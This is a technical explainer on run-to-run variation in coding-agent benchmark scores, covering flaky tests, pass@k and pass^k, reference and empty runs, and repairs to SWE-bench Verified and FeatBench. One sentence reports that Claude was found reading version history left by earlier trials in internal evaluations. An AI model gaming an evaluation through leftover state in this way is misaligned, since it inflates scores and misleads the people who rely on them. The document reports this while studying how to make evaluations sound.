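# Flaky tests, changing environments and run-to-run variation in coding-agent benchmark scores

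## How a coding score is produced and where noise enters

A coding-agent benchmark is a set of programming problems with automated tests attached. An AI system attempts each problem, software runs the tests on its work, and the score is the share of problems whose tests pass. Developers quote these scores when they release models, and companies use them to choose between models, often based on differences of a few percentage points. The score depends on the system's skill, but also on tests that pass and fail at random, the machine's memory, and variation in the system's work from one attempt to the next.

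A *task* is one benchmark problem. It consists of an instruction, tests, a container image (a packaged file system holding the operating system and software that the problem needs) and a *reference solution*, which is a known-correct answer. An *agent* is a language model and its *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control loop through which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The *harness* is the software that starts the containers, launches the agent, applies its work and runs the tests. A *trial* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a *run* is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one trial per task. Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, also calls the scaffold an "agent harness".

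The definition of an agent should include the scaffold because the scaffold affects the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### One SWE-bench task from start to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that the project's maintainers accepted. For example, django__django-13371 comes from pull request 13371 of the web framework Django. Many evaluators now use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clarity and fair tests.

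Jimenez and colleagues turned a pull request into a task by taking a snapshot of the code from just before the change and using the bug report or feature request (the "issue") as the instruction. They split the change into two patches, which are text files that list lines to add and remove. Edits to test files became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference solution, which SWE-bench users call the gold patch.

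They then ran the affected test files once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that failed without the patch and passed with it went onto a list named FAIL_TO_PASS, and these check whether the agent has fixed the problem. Tests that passed both times went onto PASS_TO_PASS, and these check that the agent has broken nothing else. They discarded candidates that had no FAIL_TO_PASS test or would not install or run, which left 2,294 of 11,407. Because each test ran only once with the patch and once without it, a test that passes only nine times in ten could easily have got onto PASS_TO_PASS.

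The container image for a task has three layers, which Epoch AI describes using a Django example: a base layer with the operating system, an environment layer on top of it, and an instance layer specific to the task. The 850 Django tasks in the full benchmark share 12 environment layers, with about 70 tasks per layer, so a fault in one of these layers can spoil dozens of verdicts.

The agent receives the snapshot and the issue text, while the harness withholds the gold patch and the new tests. In the 2023 experiments, a model received a selection of files and wrote its patch in one response. Current agents work inside the container over many turns, searching the code, editing it and running tests of their own, but their final output is still a patch.

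Grading starts from the original snapshot. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues published, the harness installs the project, applies the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. If the agent's patch does not apply, even after an automatic repair, it scores zero. Otherwise the harness extracts each test's status from the log and compares the statuses with the two lists. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed.

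SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the current code, shows some changes to these rules. A skipped PASS_TO_PASS test no longer counts against the agent, but a skipped FAIL_TO_PASS test still does. The code also labels a patch "partial" if it passes some FAIL_TO_PASS tests and breaks nothing, though a partial patch earns no credit in the score. Different versions of the harness can therefore produce different verdicts for the same patch.

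This all-or-nothing rule magnifies small faults. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. Suppose each of those 52 tests independently failed on correct code once in a thousand runs. A correct patch would then fail the task about 5% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 0.05. The failure rate would be higher for tasks with more tests, and some have thousands.

The share of trials whose work passes all required tests is the *pass rate*. SWE-bench papers call it the resolved rate or resolution rate.

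### Grading the container instead of a patch

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, such as compiling software, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. Much of this work cannot be captured in a patch, so the harness keeps the agent's container, copies the tests into it after the agent has finished, and checks the final state, as Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* explains. Harbor's *Task Structure* documents the format that Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses, in which a test script typically writes 1 for success or 0 for failure to a file that the harness then reads.

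The two designs can go wrong in different ways. SWE-bench discards everything except the patch, so packages the agent installed or background processes it left running don't affect the result. In Terminal-Bench, these leftovers are part of what the tests examine, whether or not the task needed them. Harbor's test scripts also install their own dependencies at grading time, so a failed download can cause finished work to fail.

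Both benchmarks let users check the harness by running a task's reference solution through it. SWE-bench's *Quick Start Guide* tells new users to submit the gold patch for one task and confirm that their setup accepts it. Harbor has an "Oracle agent" that runs the reference solution inside the container. A run of this kind is a *reference run*. Its solution doesn't come from an agent under test, so any failure points to the task or the machinery.

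### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated trials. pass@1 is the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over all tasks. The pass rate of a single run estimates it, and the mean over several runs is a better estimate. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval programming benchmark, popularised this measure. pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where users need an agent to succeed every time.

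To estimate either for k greater than 1, an evaluator runs m trials per task, with m at least k, and counts the passes c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of possible selections of k trials that contain only failures. The pass^k formula gives the share that contain only passes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

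Take a benchmark of two tasks, A and B, and three agents that each make four trials at both.

| Passes out of four on A and B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 83% | 17% |

All three agents have the same pass@1. If its results continue in the same pattern, the agent in the top row will score 50% on every run, while the agent in the bottom row can score 0%, 50% or 100% on a single run.

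Raising pass@1 to the power k gives pass^k for one task with a fixed success rate, but not for a benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic gives the example of a 75% success rate, for which the probability of three passes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the model DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified with the R2E-Gym scaffold. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, the fifth power of which is 0.5%, but its measured pass^5 was 15.5% because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Its pass@5 was 52.9%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5, about 37 percentage points, is the expected share of tasks on which five attempts give a mixture of passes and failures. A single run depends most on luck on these tasks.

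### Where chance and circumstance enter

The model is the first source of variation. A language model draws one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, identical runs differ in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues point to floating-point precision, parallel computation and the batching of requests as causes. Each token influences all later ones, so two trials often diverge within the first few percent of their text and end with different solutions. The company serving the model also adds faults. When Epoch AI tested open models through different providers, it encountered rate-limit errors, empty answers and answers cut off early.

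The next source of noise is the environment during the attempt, which affects agent benchmarks much more than benchmarks that grade a text answer. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, involves a prompt, a response and a short program that picks out the chosen letter. Its scores vary too, but no memory limit or broken package can change what the model answers. A coding agent installs packages, starts programs and runs tests in the environment, and it chooses its next step from the results. The 60,000 trials of Bjarnason and colleagues included 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per trial, and the environment can respond differently to each call. A test that fails at random can affect the result even before grading begins, because an agent that sees the failure may rewrite code that was already correct.

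Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, that requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container is killed during installation, before the agent has started writing a solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library and do not reach the limit. Time limits can have a similar effect when the model service responds slowly. Anthropic also observed anecdotally that pass rates varied with the time of day, and suspected that traffic on the service was the cause.

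Earlier trials can also affect later ones if they share an environment. Leftover files or exhausted disk space can make several trials fail together. Shared state can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found its model Claude reading the version history left by previous trials.

Grading can vary even after the agent has finished its work. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code, and others exceed their time limit when the machine is busy. Reading results from the test logs is also error-prone. In the Java projects that SWE-bench covers, concurrent processes can print a test's name and its result on separate lines with other output in between, so the harness includes special code to match them.

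Scores vary between runs because the agent produces different work each time (*agent variation*) and because the same finished work can get a different verdict when it is graded again (*grading noise*). Re-grading saved work separates the two. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Re-running finished programs from scratch changed the score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents and the model services behind them. But this task had a numerical score and no unit tests, and a benchmark with flaky tests can have far more grading noise.

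After grading, evaluators must decide how to count trials that crashed. The SWE-bench harness searches its logs for problems such as exhausted memory or a lost connection to the container software. It flags the affected trials but still counts them as unsolved. Other evaluators leave out tasks that cause problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 300 tasks would score 62.9% out of 477 and 60% out of 500.

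The choice of tasks also affects every score, even if nothing goes wrong in a run. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and more than 80% come from just five projects. An agent that happens to be good at Django would score lower on a different selection of Python projects, and rerunning the same 500 tasks would not show this.

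### Random and systematic error

Repeating the run reduces some of these errors but not others. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch for every task in a 100-task benchmark, so its score should be 100%. Ninety-eight tasks have sound tests, one has a flaky test that fails a correct patch one time in ten, and one has a faulty test that always rejects correct patches.

A single run gives 99% nine times in ten and 98% otherwise. This variation is *random error*, and averaging n runs divides its standard deviation by the square root of n. On the flaky task, the standard deviation of the agent's average result is 0.3 after one run, 0.1 after nine and 0.03 after a hundred. The always-failing task lowers the score by one percentage point in every run, a *systematic error* that averaging does not reduce.

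The flaky task also introduces a systematic error. The agent's patch is correct every time, but the task's average settles at 0.9, so the benchmark score converges on 98.9%, which is 0.1 percentage points too low. More runs make the score steadier, but only repairing or removing the test corrects the error.

Systematic errors in real benchmarks can be large. Brand and Denain examined 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid, for example because the tests required something the issue never mentioned. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is flawed. Their standard was deliberately strict, so 10% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. According to Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published computational research. The grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…",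 some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The two changes were made together, so the faulty grading accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

A systematic error matters less in a comparison if it affects both agents equally. The task that always fails lowers both scores by one point, so the difference between them stays the same. A tight memory limit can distort the comparison, because it can lower the score of an agent that installs large packages without affecting an agent that works without them. Running both agents more times under the same limit would measure the difference in their scores more precisely, but would not remove the error.

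## Finding and repairing flaky tests

Evaluators can find many of these faults before any agent attempts a task by running the reference solution several times, since it should always pass. If it passes on one run and fails on the next, a flaky test is a likely cause. Coding benchmarks take many of their tests from real projects, where flaky tests are common.

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) found that about 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, were flaky over one week. The 16% figure and the weekly 1.5% figure can both be right, because a test that fails a few times a year seldom fails in any given week. Google's engineers introduced new flaky tests about as fast as they fixed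 old ones.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) has the broadest figures for Python, the language of SWE-bench's projects. The researchers ran the tests of 22,352 packages 400 times, 200 in a fixed order and 200 in random orders. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 (0.86%) were flaky, and these came from only 4.5% of the projects. About 59% of the flaky tests depended on the order in which tests ran. Another 28% failed because of the testing infrastructure, for example when a package would not install. The researchers classified 100 of the remaining flaky tests by hand and attributed 42 to network calls and 37 to randomness.

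*Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases* (Parry, 2023) reviews a study by Luo and colleagues of 201 repairs to flaky tests, mostly in Java. In 37% of them, the test had not waited properly for a background operation, which was the cause in only 3 of the 100 Python cases. An evaluator should therefore use the benchmark's languages to decide which faults to look for first.

### What makes a test flaky

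The short examples below are simplified, but most follow tests that researchers found in real projects.

Python sets have no defined order. By default, Python 3.3 and later versions choose a random seed for the hash function each time they start, so the same set of words can come out in a different order in the next run.

```python
def test_labels():
    assert list({"bug", "docs"}) == ["bug", "docs"]
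```

A test that expects a list in a fixed order will pass in some runs and fail in others if the order varies. Sorting the list before comparing it solves the problem. File listings can cause similar failures. Gruber and colleagues found a test that expected a.txt to come before b.txt, although the function that lists a directory does not guarantee any order.

Tests that share a process can also affect each other through shared data.

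```python
options = []

def test_add_option():
    options.append("debug")
    assert "debug" in options

def test_no_options():
    assert options == []
```

The second test passes alone and fails after the first. Parry gives a real case from Hydra, a configuration library from Facebook, in which one test adds a string to a list that other tests receive as input. Researchers call a test like `test_no_options` a victim, and they call a test brittle if it passes only after another test has set something up. Gruber and colleagues counted 3,168 victims and 738 brittle tests. Order dependence can stay hidden as long as the harness runs the same tests in the same order. It appears when an evaluator runs only some of the tests or spreads them over parallel processes.

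Concurrency adds a dependence on timing, because the operating system decides when each thread (a strand of work within a program) gets to run.

```python
def test_worker():
    done = []
    Thread(target=lambda: done.append(1)).start()
    sleep(0.01)
    assert done == [1]
```

A test that gives a background thread ten milliseconds to finish will usually pass, but on a busy machine the thread may not have started by then. The repair is to wait for the thread to finish rather than for a fixed time. Developers of Home Assistant, a home-automation program, repaired such a test by adding one line that waits for all pending work. In other cases the fault is in the program. If two threads change the same data and the result depends on which one gets there first, the test's occasional failures are caused by a real bug.

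A test that reads the clock can fail because of the moment at which it runs.

```python
def test_next_run():
    job = schedule(every_minutes=5)
    assert job.next_run() - now() >= seconds(1)
```

Gruber and colleagues found a test like this in a library for scheduling jobs. It fails if it starts in the last second of the five-minute interval before the job is due, which happens about once in 300 runs. Other tests fail around midnight or in a different time zone. Developers can avoid all of these failures by giving the tests a fixed, artificial time.

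Network calls make the verdict depend on somebody else's server.

```python
def test_geocoder():
    reply = requests.get(GEOCODER_URL, timeout=10)
    assert reply.ok
```

The original test belongs to a library that converts addresses into coordinates. It failed when an online service took longer than ten seconds to respond. Using a recorded response would make the test repeatable, but blocking network access without supplying one would make it fail every time.

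Scarce resources can turn a sound-looking tolerance into a source of failures. The next example comes from a Python library called cvbase.

```python
def test_timer():
    timer = Timer()
    sleep(1)
    assert abs(timer.since_start() - 1) < 0.01
```

Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, found that the cvbase test passed all 100 runs on an unloaded machine but failed 6 of 100 when they put the machine under artificial load. An evaluator who checks the reference solutions one at a time on a quiet server could miss such a test, then see it fail when dozens of agents share the server. Listfield found that tests using more memory were more likely to be flaky, with a fitted rate of 1.5% for the lightest tests and 9.2% at the 95th percentile of memory use. This is a correlation, and tests that use more memory also tend to involve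 more components that can fail.

Random numbers were the second most common cause in the Python sample. One test shuffled a deck of cards and checked that the top card had changed. It fails about once in fifty runs because the same card can land on top again. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable.

### From a flaky test to a rejected patch

Under the all-or-nothing rule, even very rare spurious failures add up on tasks with many tests. If a task has 200 required tests and each one independently fails spuriously once in 2,000 runs, the chance of rejecting a correct patch is 1 − (1 − 1/2000)^200, or about 9.5%.

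Treating flaky test failures as independent is a strong assumption. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail in the same runs. The average cluster had 13.5 tests. Unreliable networks and unstable external dependencies were the main shared causes.

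When test failures cluster, the rejection rate is lower for a given failure rate per test. If the 200 tests formed ten groups of 20, and each group always failed as a whole, the chance of rejection would be 1 − (1 − 1/2000)^10, or about 0.5%. But a shared cause such as a network outage can also affect many tasks in the same run, which makes the overall score vary more from run to run. Clustering also makes repairs easier, because removing one shared cause can stabilise a dozen tests.

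### How many reference runs are enough

If a task's reference solution fails its tests one time in ten, the chance that it passes ten runs in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%. An evaluator needs 29 runs to catch the flakiness with 95% probability, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05.

| How often the task rejects its reference solution | Passes three runs | Passes ten runs | Runs needed to catch it with 95% probability |
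|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 2,995 |

Benchmark builders often run the tests only three times to check for flakiness. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that makes SWE-bench-style tasks, runs each task's reference solution three times in separate containers, and keeps the task only if all three runs give identical results. This check removes most tasks that fail half of the time but keeps nearly three quarters of those that fail one time in ten.

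By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who sees a test pass ten times in a row can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. After 100 passes in a row, the limit is about 3%.

Real flaky tests often fail only rarely. Gruber and colleagues estimated that ten reruns reveal at most a third of the flaky tests that do not depend on test order, and that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a passing test is not flaky. Once a flaky test has failed, one rerun is usually enough to expose it, because most flaky tests pass most of the time.

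Even many runs on one machine may not show whether a test is flaky on another. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that Gruber's team had confirmed as flaky and ran each 100 times on their own hardware. Only 35.8% of the tests both passed and failed. They also tried Shaker, a tool that loads the processor and memory during the runs to provoke failures. Shaker had found 95% of the flaky tests in an Android benchmark, but it found only 37.2% of the Python ones, which was not a significant improvement over plain reruns. This is because load has little effect on tests that fail because of randomness or a slow web service. Reference runs should therefore use the same machines, network and number of parallel containers that the agents will use.

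Evaluators don't need to track down every rare failure. If 50 tasks in a 500-task benchmark each reject a correct patch once in 100 gradings, even an agent that solves all 50 loses only half a task on average, or 0.1 percentage points. A single task that always rejects correct patches lowers the score of an agent that solves it by 0.2 points. Ten to thirty reference runs are enough to find most of the tasks that could noticeably change a score.

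### Flakiness in SWE-bench Lite

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of flakiness in a coding-agent benchmark while studying how many problems a model can solve with up to 250 attempts at each. In *Large Language Monkeys*, they graded the same patches repeatedly on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and found that 34 tasks (11.3%) had flaky test suites. Of these, 25 came from Django and four from Requests, a library for making web requests.

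The 11.3% flakiness rate describes the benchmark as it ran in 2024 and may not hold for current images or other subsets. It is also a poor guide to the size of the error in a score, because a task counts as flaky however rarely its verdict changed. When Brown and colleagues removed the 34 flaky tasks, their main results followed the same trend.

For 30 of the 34 tasks, the verdict on the reference solution itself changed between gradings, so repeated reference runs could have exposed them. The researchers observed flakiness in the other four only on patches that the model had written. They traced two tasks to Python sets. The difference between a stable patch and a flaky one can be as small as this:

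```python
def labels(items):            # reference solution
    return sorted(set(items))

def labels(items):            # an agent's patch
    return list(set(items))
```

If the test expects the labels in alphabetical order, the reference solution always passes, but the agent's patch passes only when the set happens to produce the labels in that order. Rerunning the reference solution, even a thousand times, would not reveal the problem.

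The evaluator has to read the instruction to decide whether to repair the test. If the instruction asked for an ordered result, the test is right and the patch is wrong, though it sometimes passes by chance. If the instruction did not mention order, the patch is correct and the test is too strict. Fixing Python's hash seed would give this patch the same verdict every time, but whether it passed or failed would depend on the seed chosen.

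Evaluators can find cases like this by grading the agents' saved patches more than once and examining any with mixed verdicts. If a patch passes half of the time, three runs will miss the problem in a quarter of cases, and five runs will miss it in about 6%. Testing more than one known-correct solution also helps. CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, comes with many solutions that are supposed to be correct. Brown and colleagues ran these through the tests for 122 problems and found that 35 problems had at least one solution that failed. Some problems allowed several right answers but the tests accepted only one, and some tests used inputs that broke the problem's rules.

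### Checking a benchmark before using it

Reference runs show whether correct work can pass. An *empty run*, in which the harness grades a submission that changes nothing, shows whether missing work fails. Every task should fail an empty run. If one passes, its tests do not check what the instruction asks for, or the harness is reporting success by mistake. The two kinds of run fit into one procedure:

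1. Set up the harness, images, machines and level of parallelism exactly as for the real evaluation.
2. Grade the reference solution for every task at least ten times, each time in a fresh container. Spread the runs over several hours and, if possible, several machines.
3. Do several empty runs. If the harness rejects an empty patch without running the tests, submit a harmless change such as a new comment.
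4. Sort the tasks into those that always gave the right verdict, those that sometimes did and those that never did. Read the logs of the last two groups to find the failing tests and their causes.
5. Repair or remove the faults, then repeat both kinds of run from the beginning.
6. After the agents have finished, grade their saved work again and look for mixed verdicts.

Spreading the runs out helps because infrastructure failures can come in bulk. Gruber and colleagues often saw every run on one machine fail for a short period. Ten runs in quick succession could all fall inside such a period or all miss it. Several empty runs are useful because a flaky test can pass by luck. If the agent's task is to repair a race condition, for example, the test may sometimes pass on the unrepaired code.

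Evaluators need fresh runs after a repair to measure the remaining flakiness, because the old runs understate it. If an evaluator keeps only the tasks that passed all five reference runs, those tasks have a perfect score on the five runs, even though some flaky ones will have passed by chance.

Reference runs also catch mistakes in a harness. *SWE-bench* supplies the right test command and log-reading code for each project, but *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) used its own versions. When it graded the reference solutions for 50 sampled tasks, 23 failed every time. It found five root causes, none involving a model. In seven tasks, for example, the test runner's generated names no longer matched those on SWE-bench's lists. Without the audit, these would have looked like agent failures.

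### Ten reference runs on SWE-bench Verified

*Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, May 2026) is the most detailed published account of such checks. The Centre, a software-engineering research group, wanted to evaluate coding agents and began with SWE-bench Verified.

The Centre's first problem came from OpenHands, the scaffold it had chosen. SWE-bench installs each project in one directory, and the tests import the code from there. OpenHands copied the files to another directory and let the model work on the copy, so the tests ran without the model's changes. The Centre worked around this and then tested the reference solutions, but only 454 of 500 passed. After it downloaded the official images again, 481 passed. It suspected that the way it had built the first images had caused the extra failures.

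The remaining 19 failures had several causes. Three tasks from the astronomy library Astropy had known faults, and some tests were flaky. The Centre's corporate network also required proxy settings inside each container, which made some projects' tests fail. To remove the proxy problem, the Centre set up a clean environment outside its network and ran the reference solutions ten times. Of the tasks, 491 passed every time, two passed nine times out of ten and seven never passed. An average of 492.8 tasks, or 98.56%, passed per run.

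Most of this error seems to have been constant, judging by the Centre's own figures, although the Centre described it as a moving ceiling and a source of noise in every score. Only two tasks changed verdict, so the reference pass rate could vary by at most 0.4 percentage points between these runs. The seven permanent failures together lowered it by 1.4 points in every run. The earlier setup faults had much larger effects, of 9.2 points for the first images and 3.8 points for the second. On this benchmark, a faulty local setup was a bigger risk to an evaluator in 2026 than flaky tests, although ten runs would miss most tasks that fail once in a hundred runs.

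### Repairing FeatBench

The Centre then moved to FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks from 25 Python projects in which agents add features instead of fixing bugs. The released harness could not run tasks in parallel, and one experiment could take almost a week. GPT-5 scored 21.8%, compared with 29.94% in the paper that introduced the benchmark. When the Centre ran the reference solutions five times, they averaged only 37.31%.

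| Version | Tasks | Reference runs | Mean pass rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 156 | 5 | 37.31% | 4.21 |
| Dependencies repaired (harness v1.1) | 156 | 5 | 83.33% | 1.92 |
| Harness v1.1, unstable tasks removed | 112 | 8 | 98.66% | 1.17 |
| Harness v1.1, flaky tests removed | 131 | 4 | 84.54% | 8.30 |
| Moved to Harbor | 156 | 10 | 95.19% | 0.92 |
| Harbor, final version (v1.3-Verified) | 155 | 10 | 99.81% | 0.31 |
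| Original harness with later repairs | 156 | 6 | 87.71% | 5.25 |
| Original harness with later repairs and retries | 156 | 5 | 94.36% | 2.81 |

The largest gain came from repairing the environments. About a third of the tasks came from Conan, a package manager for C and C++, and all of them had failed, apparently because of how a build tool was configured. The Centre suspected that something in the environment had changed since the benchmark's release. It repaired the dependencies, which raised the reference pass rate from 37.31% to 83.33%.

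They also raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.03%, or from 34 tasks to 64. Agent variation could account for a few of those 30 tasks, but is unlikely to account for most of them. Dividing a score by the reference pass rate to correct for broken tasks can mislead. Here it gives 58% before the repairs (21.8/37.31) and 49% after them (41.03/83.33). The tasks that worked before the repairs were not a fair sample of the benchmark, possibly because the broken tasks were harder.

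With the dependencies repaired, about 130 tasks passed in a typical run, but not always the same ones. Only 112 passed in all five runs. In a separate series of 20 runs, only 66 passed every time, and that number was still falling when the series ended. Many tasks can therefore be unreliable even when the average number passing is high.

The Centre next tried keeping only the 112 tasks with five passes. Eight new runs averaged 98.66%. The remaining 1.34% were failures on tasks that had passed the selection by luck or had been affected by something new. Scores on this subset were much steadier, but it excluded 28% of the benchmark.

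To recover some of the lost tasks, the Centre then removed individual flaky tests that were unrelated to the requested feature. This gave 131 tasks, but the average fell to 84.54% and the standard deviation rose to 8.30 points. If the tasks had failed independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 3.2 points. A shared cause probably made many tasks fail together in some of the four runs, as in the clusters that Parry and colleagues found. Deleting individual tests does not remove such a cause.

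The Centre moved the benchmark to Harbor, the framework that Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses, which gave better control over parallel containers and resources. Selecting individual tests by name had caused unexpected failures, so the Centre switched to running whole test files and reading only the results it needed. Some tests failed when they ran in parallel or alongside other files, so the Centre wrote rules to isolate them. It also installed missing modules and set the memory for each task separately. The original 156 tasks reached 95.19% on Harbor, with a standard deviation below one point.

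The final version reached 99.81% over ten runs, with three failed verdicts out of 1,550 and seven perfect runs. The Centre had removed only one task and 0.2% of the tests. Removing one task out of 156 could not have added a full percentage point to the 95.19%, so most of the last gain must have come from the other repairs and the removed tests.

The Centre also applied its repairs to the original harness, where the reference pass rate was 87.71%. Adding automatic test retries raised it to 94.36%, still below Harbor's result. Retries also give wrong patches more chances to pass, but these runs could not measure that effect because they used only correct solutions.

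### Fixing, dropping or rerunning

Fixing the cause is the best remedy when the evaluator can find it. The task stays in the benchmark, its tests still check everything they did before, and one repair may help many tasks. However, repairs take work, and scores from before and after them are no longer comparable. GPT-5's two FeatBench scores came from the same tasks, but anyone who compared them without knowing about the repairs would think the agent had improved. A repaired benchmark therefore needs a new version number, and older agents need to be rerun on it.

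Dropping a flaky test takes less work and keeps the task. This is a reasonable choice for a PASS_TO_PASS test that covers code far from the requested change, although an agent that breaks that code will then go undetected. Dropping a FAIL_TO_PASS test is riskier. Half of the SWE-bench tasks have only one, and without it nothing would check whether the agent had solved the problem. A new empty run will reveal the missing check, because the task will pass without any change. Google has a tool that removes very flaky tests from the required set and files a bug report for their developers. Micco warned that removing them can hide a real race condition in the program.

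Dropping the whole task is the simplest remedy and changes the benchmark most. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes scores based on the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure. Dropping tasks prevents known faults in the local setup from counting against an agent, but the excluded tasks may be harder or easier than average. The evaluator should use reference and empty runs to choose which tasks to exclude before looking at any agent's results, and publish the list.

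The remaining option is to keep the flaky test and run it several times on the same finished work. The evaluator doesn't need to diagnose why the test is flaky, but the effect depends on how the evaluator combines the results.

Many harnesses rerun a failed test and accept the patch if the second attempt passes. This lets through more correct patches, but also more wrong ones. A correct patch that passes a flaky test 90% of the time would pass with probability 1 − 0.1² = 99% under this rule. A wrong patch that passes 20% of the time by luck, such as an incomplete repair of a race condition, would pass with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Google has used a more lenient rule, under which a test marked as flaky reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. The wrong patch would then pass almost half of the time.

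Under majority voting, the harness grades each patch an odd number of times and accepts it if more than half of the gradings pass. With three gradings, the correct patch passes with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, and the wrong one with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%. Brown and colleagues used 11 gradings for the flaky tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to two agents. One writes correct patches for 70% of a set of flaky tasks and the other for 30%, so the true difference is 40 percentage points. All their wrong patches are of the lucky kind.

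| Rule | Correct patch accepted | Lucky wrong patch accepted | Expected difference between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 90% | 20% | 28 points |
| Any pass in two | 99% | 36% | 25 points |
| Any pass in three | 99.9% | 49% | 20 points |
| Both of two must pass | 81% | 4% | 31 points |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 35 points |
| Majority of eleven | 99.97% | 1.2% | 40 points |

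Accepting a patch that passes any run raises both agents' scores and makes the agents harder to tell apart than a single grading does. Majority voting improves on a single grading in both respects. In practice the gap between the rules will usually be smaller, because most wrong patches fail every time. The choice of rule matters most for tasks about concurrency, ordering or timing, where an agent's mistake may cause only intermittent failures.

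Majority voting works only if each grading is more likely to be right than wrong. If a correct patch passes a flaky test only 40% of the time, a majority vote over 11 gradings accepts the patch only 25% of the time. Such a test needs repair or removal. The gradings must also be reasonably independent, because 11 gradings during the same network outage provide little more information than one.

To save computing time, an evaluator can vote over repeated gradings only for tasks known to be flaky and grade other tasks once, as Brown and colleagues did. The same rule should apply to every agent, including to patches that passed the first time, because rerunning only the failures brings back "any pass" grading. Each regrade must also use the same finished work, because giving the agent a new attempt moves the result towards pass@k. Reruns after a crash need a separate rule.

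## Keeping dependencies and images from changing

All of a benchmark's reference runs can pass at release and some can fail a year later, even if nobody has edited a task. *Drift* is a change in verdicts because packages, images, websites or test lists changed after release. The Centre for Software Excellence suspected that drift had broken many of FeatBench's environments. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found drift in 12 of the 28 tasks they repaired for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Drift is a systematic error because a drifted task usually gives the same wrong verdict every time.

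### How a task changes after release

Many projects list their dependencies as ranges, such as "version 2.20 or later". Building the task's environment then installs the newest release that fits, so two people who build it a year apart can get different versions. If a new release removes a function that the project calls, even a correct patch will fail. Epoch AI leaves some tasks out of its SWE-bench Verified runs, and its typical reasons include tests that need network access and clashes between a project and its specified dependencies.

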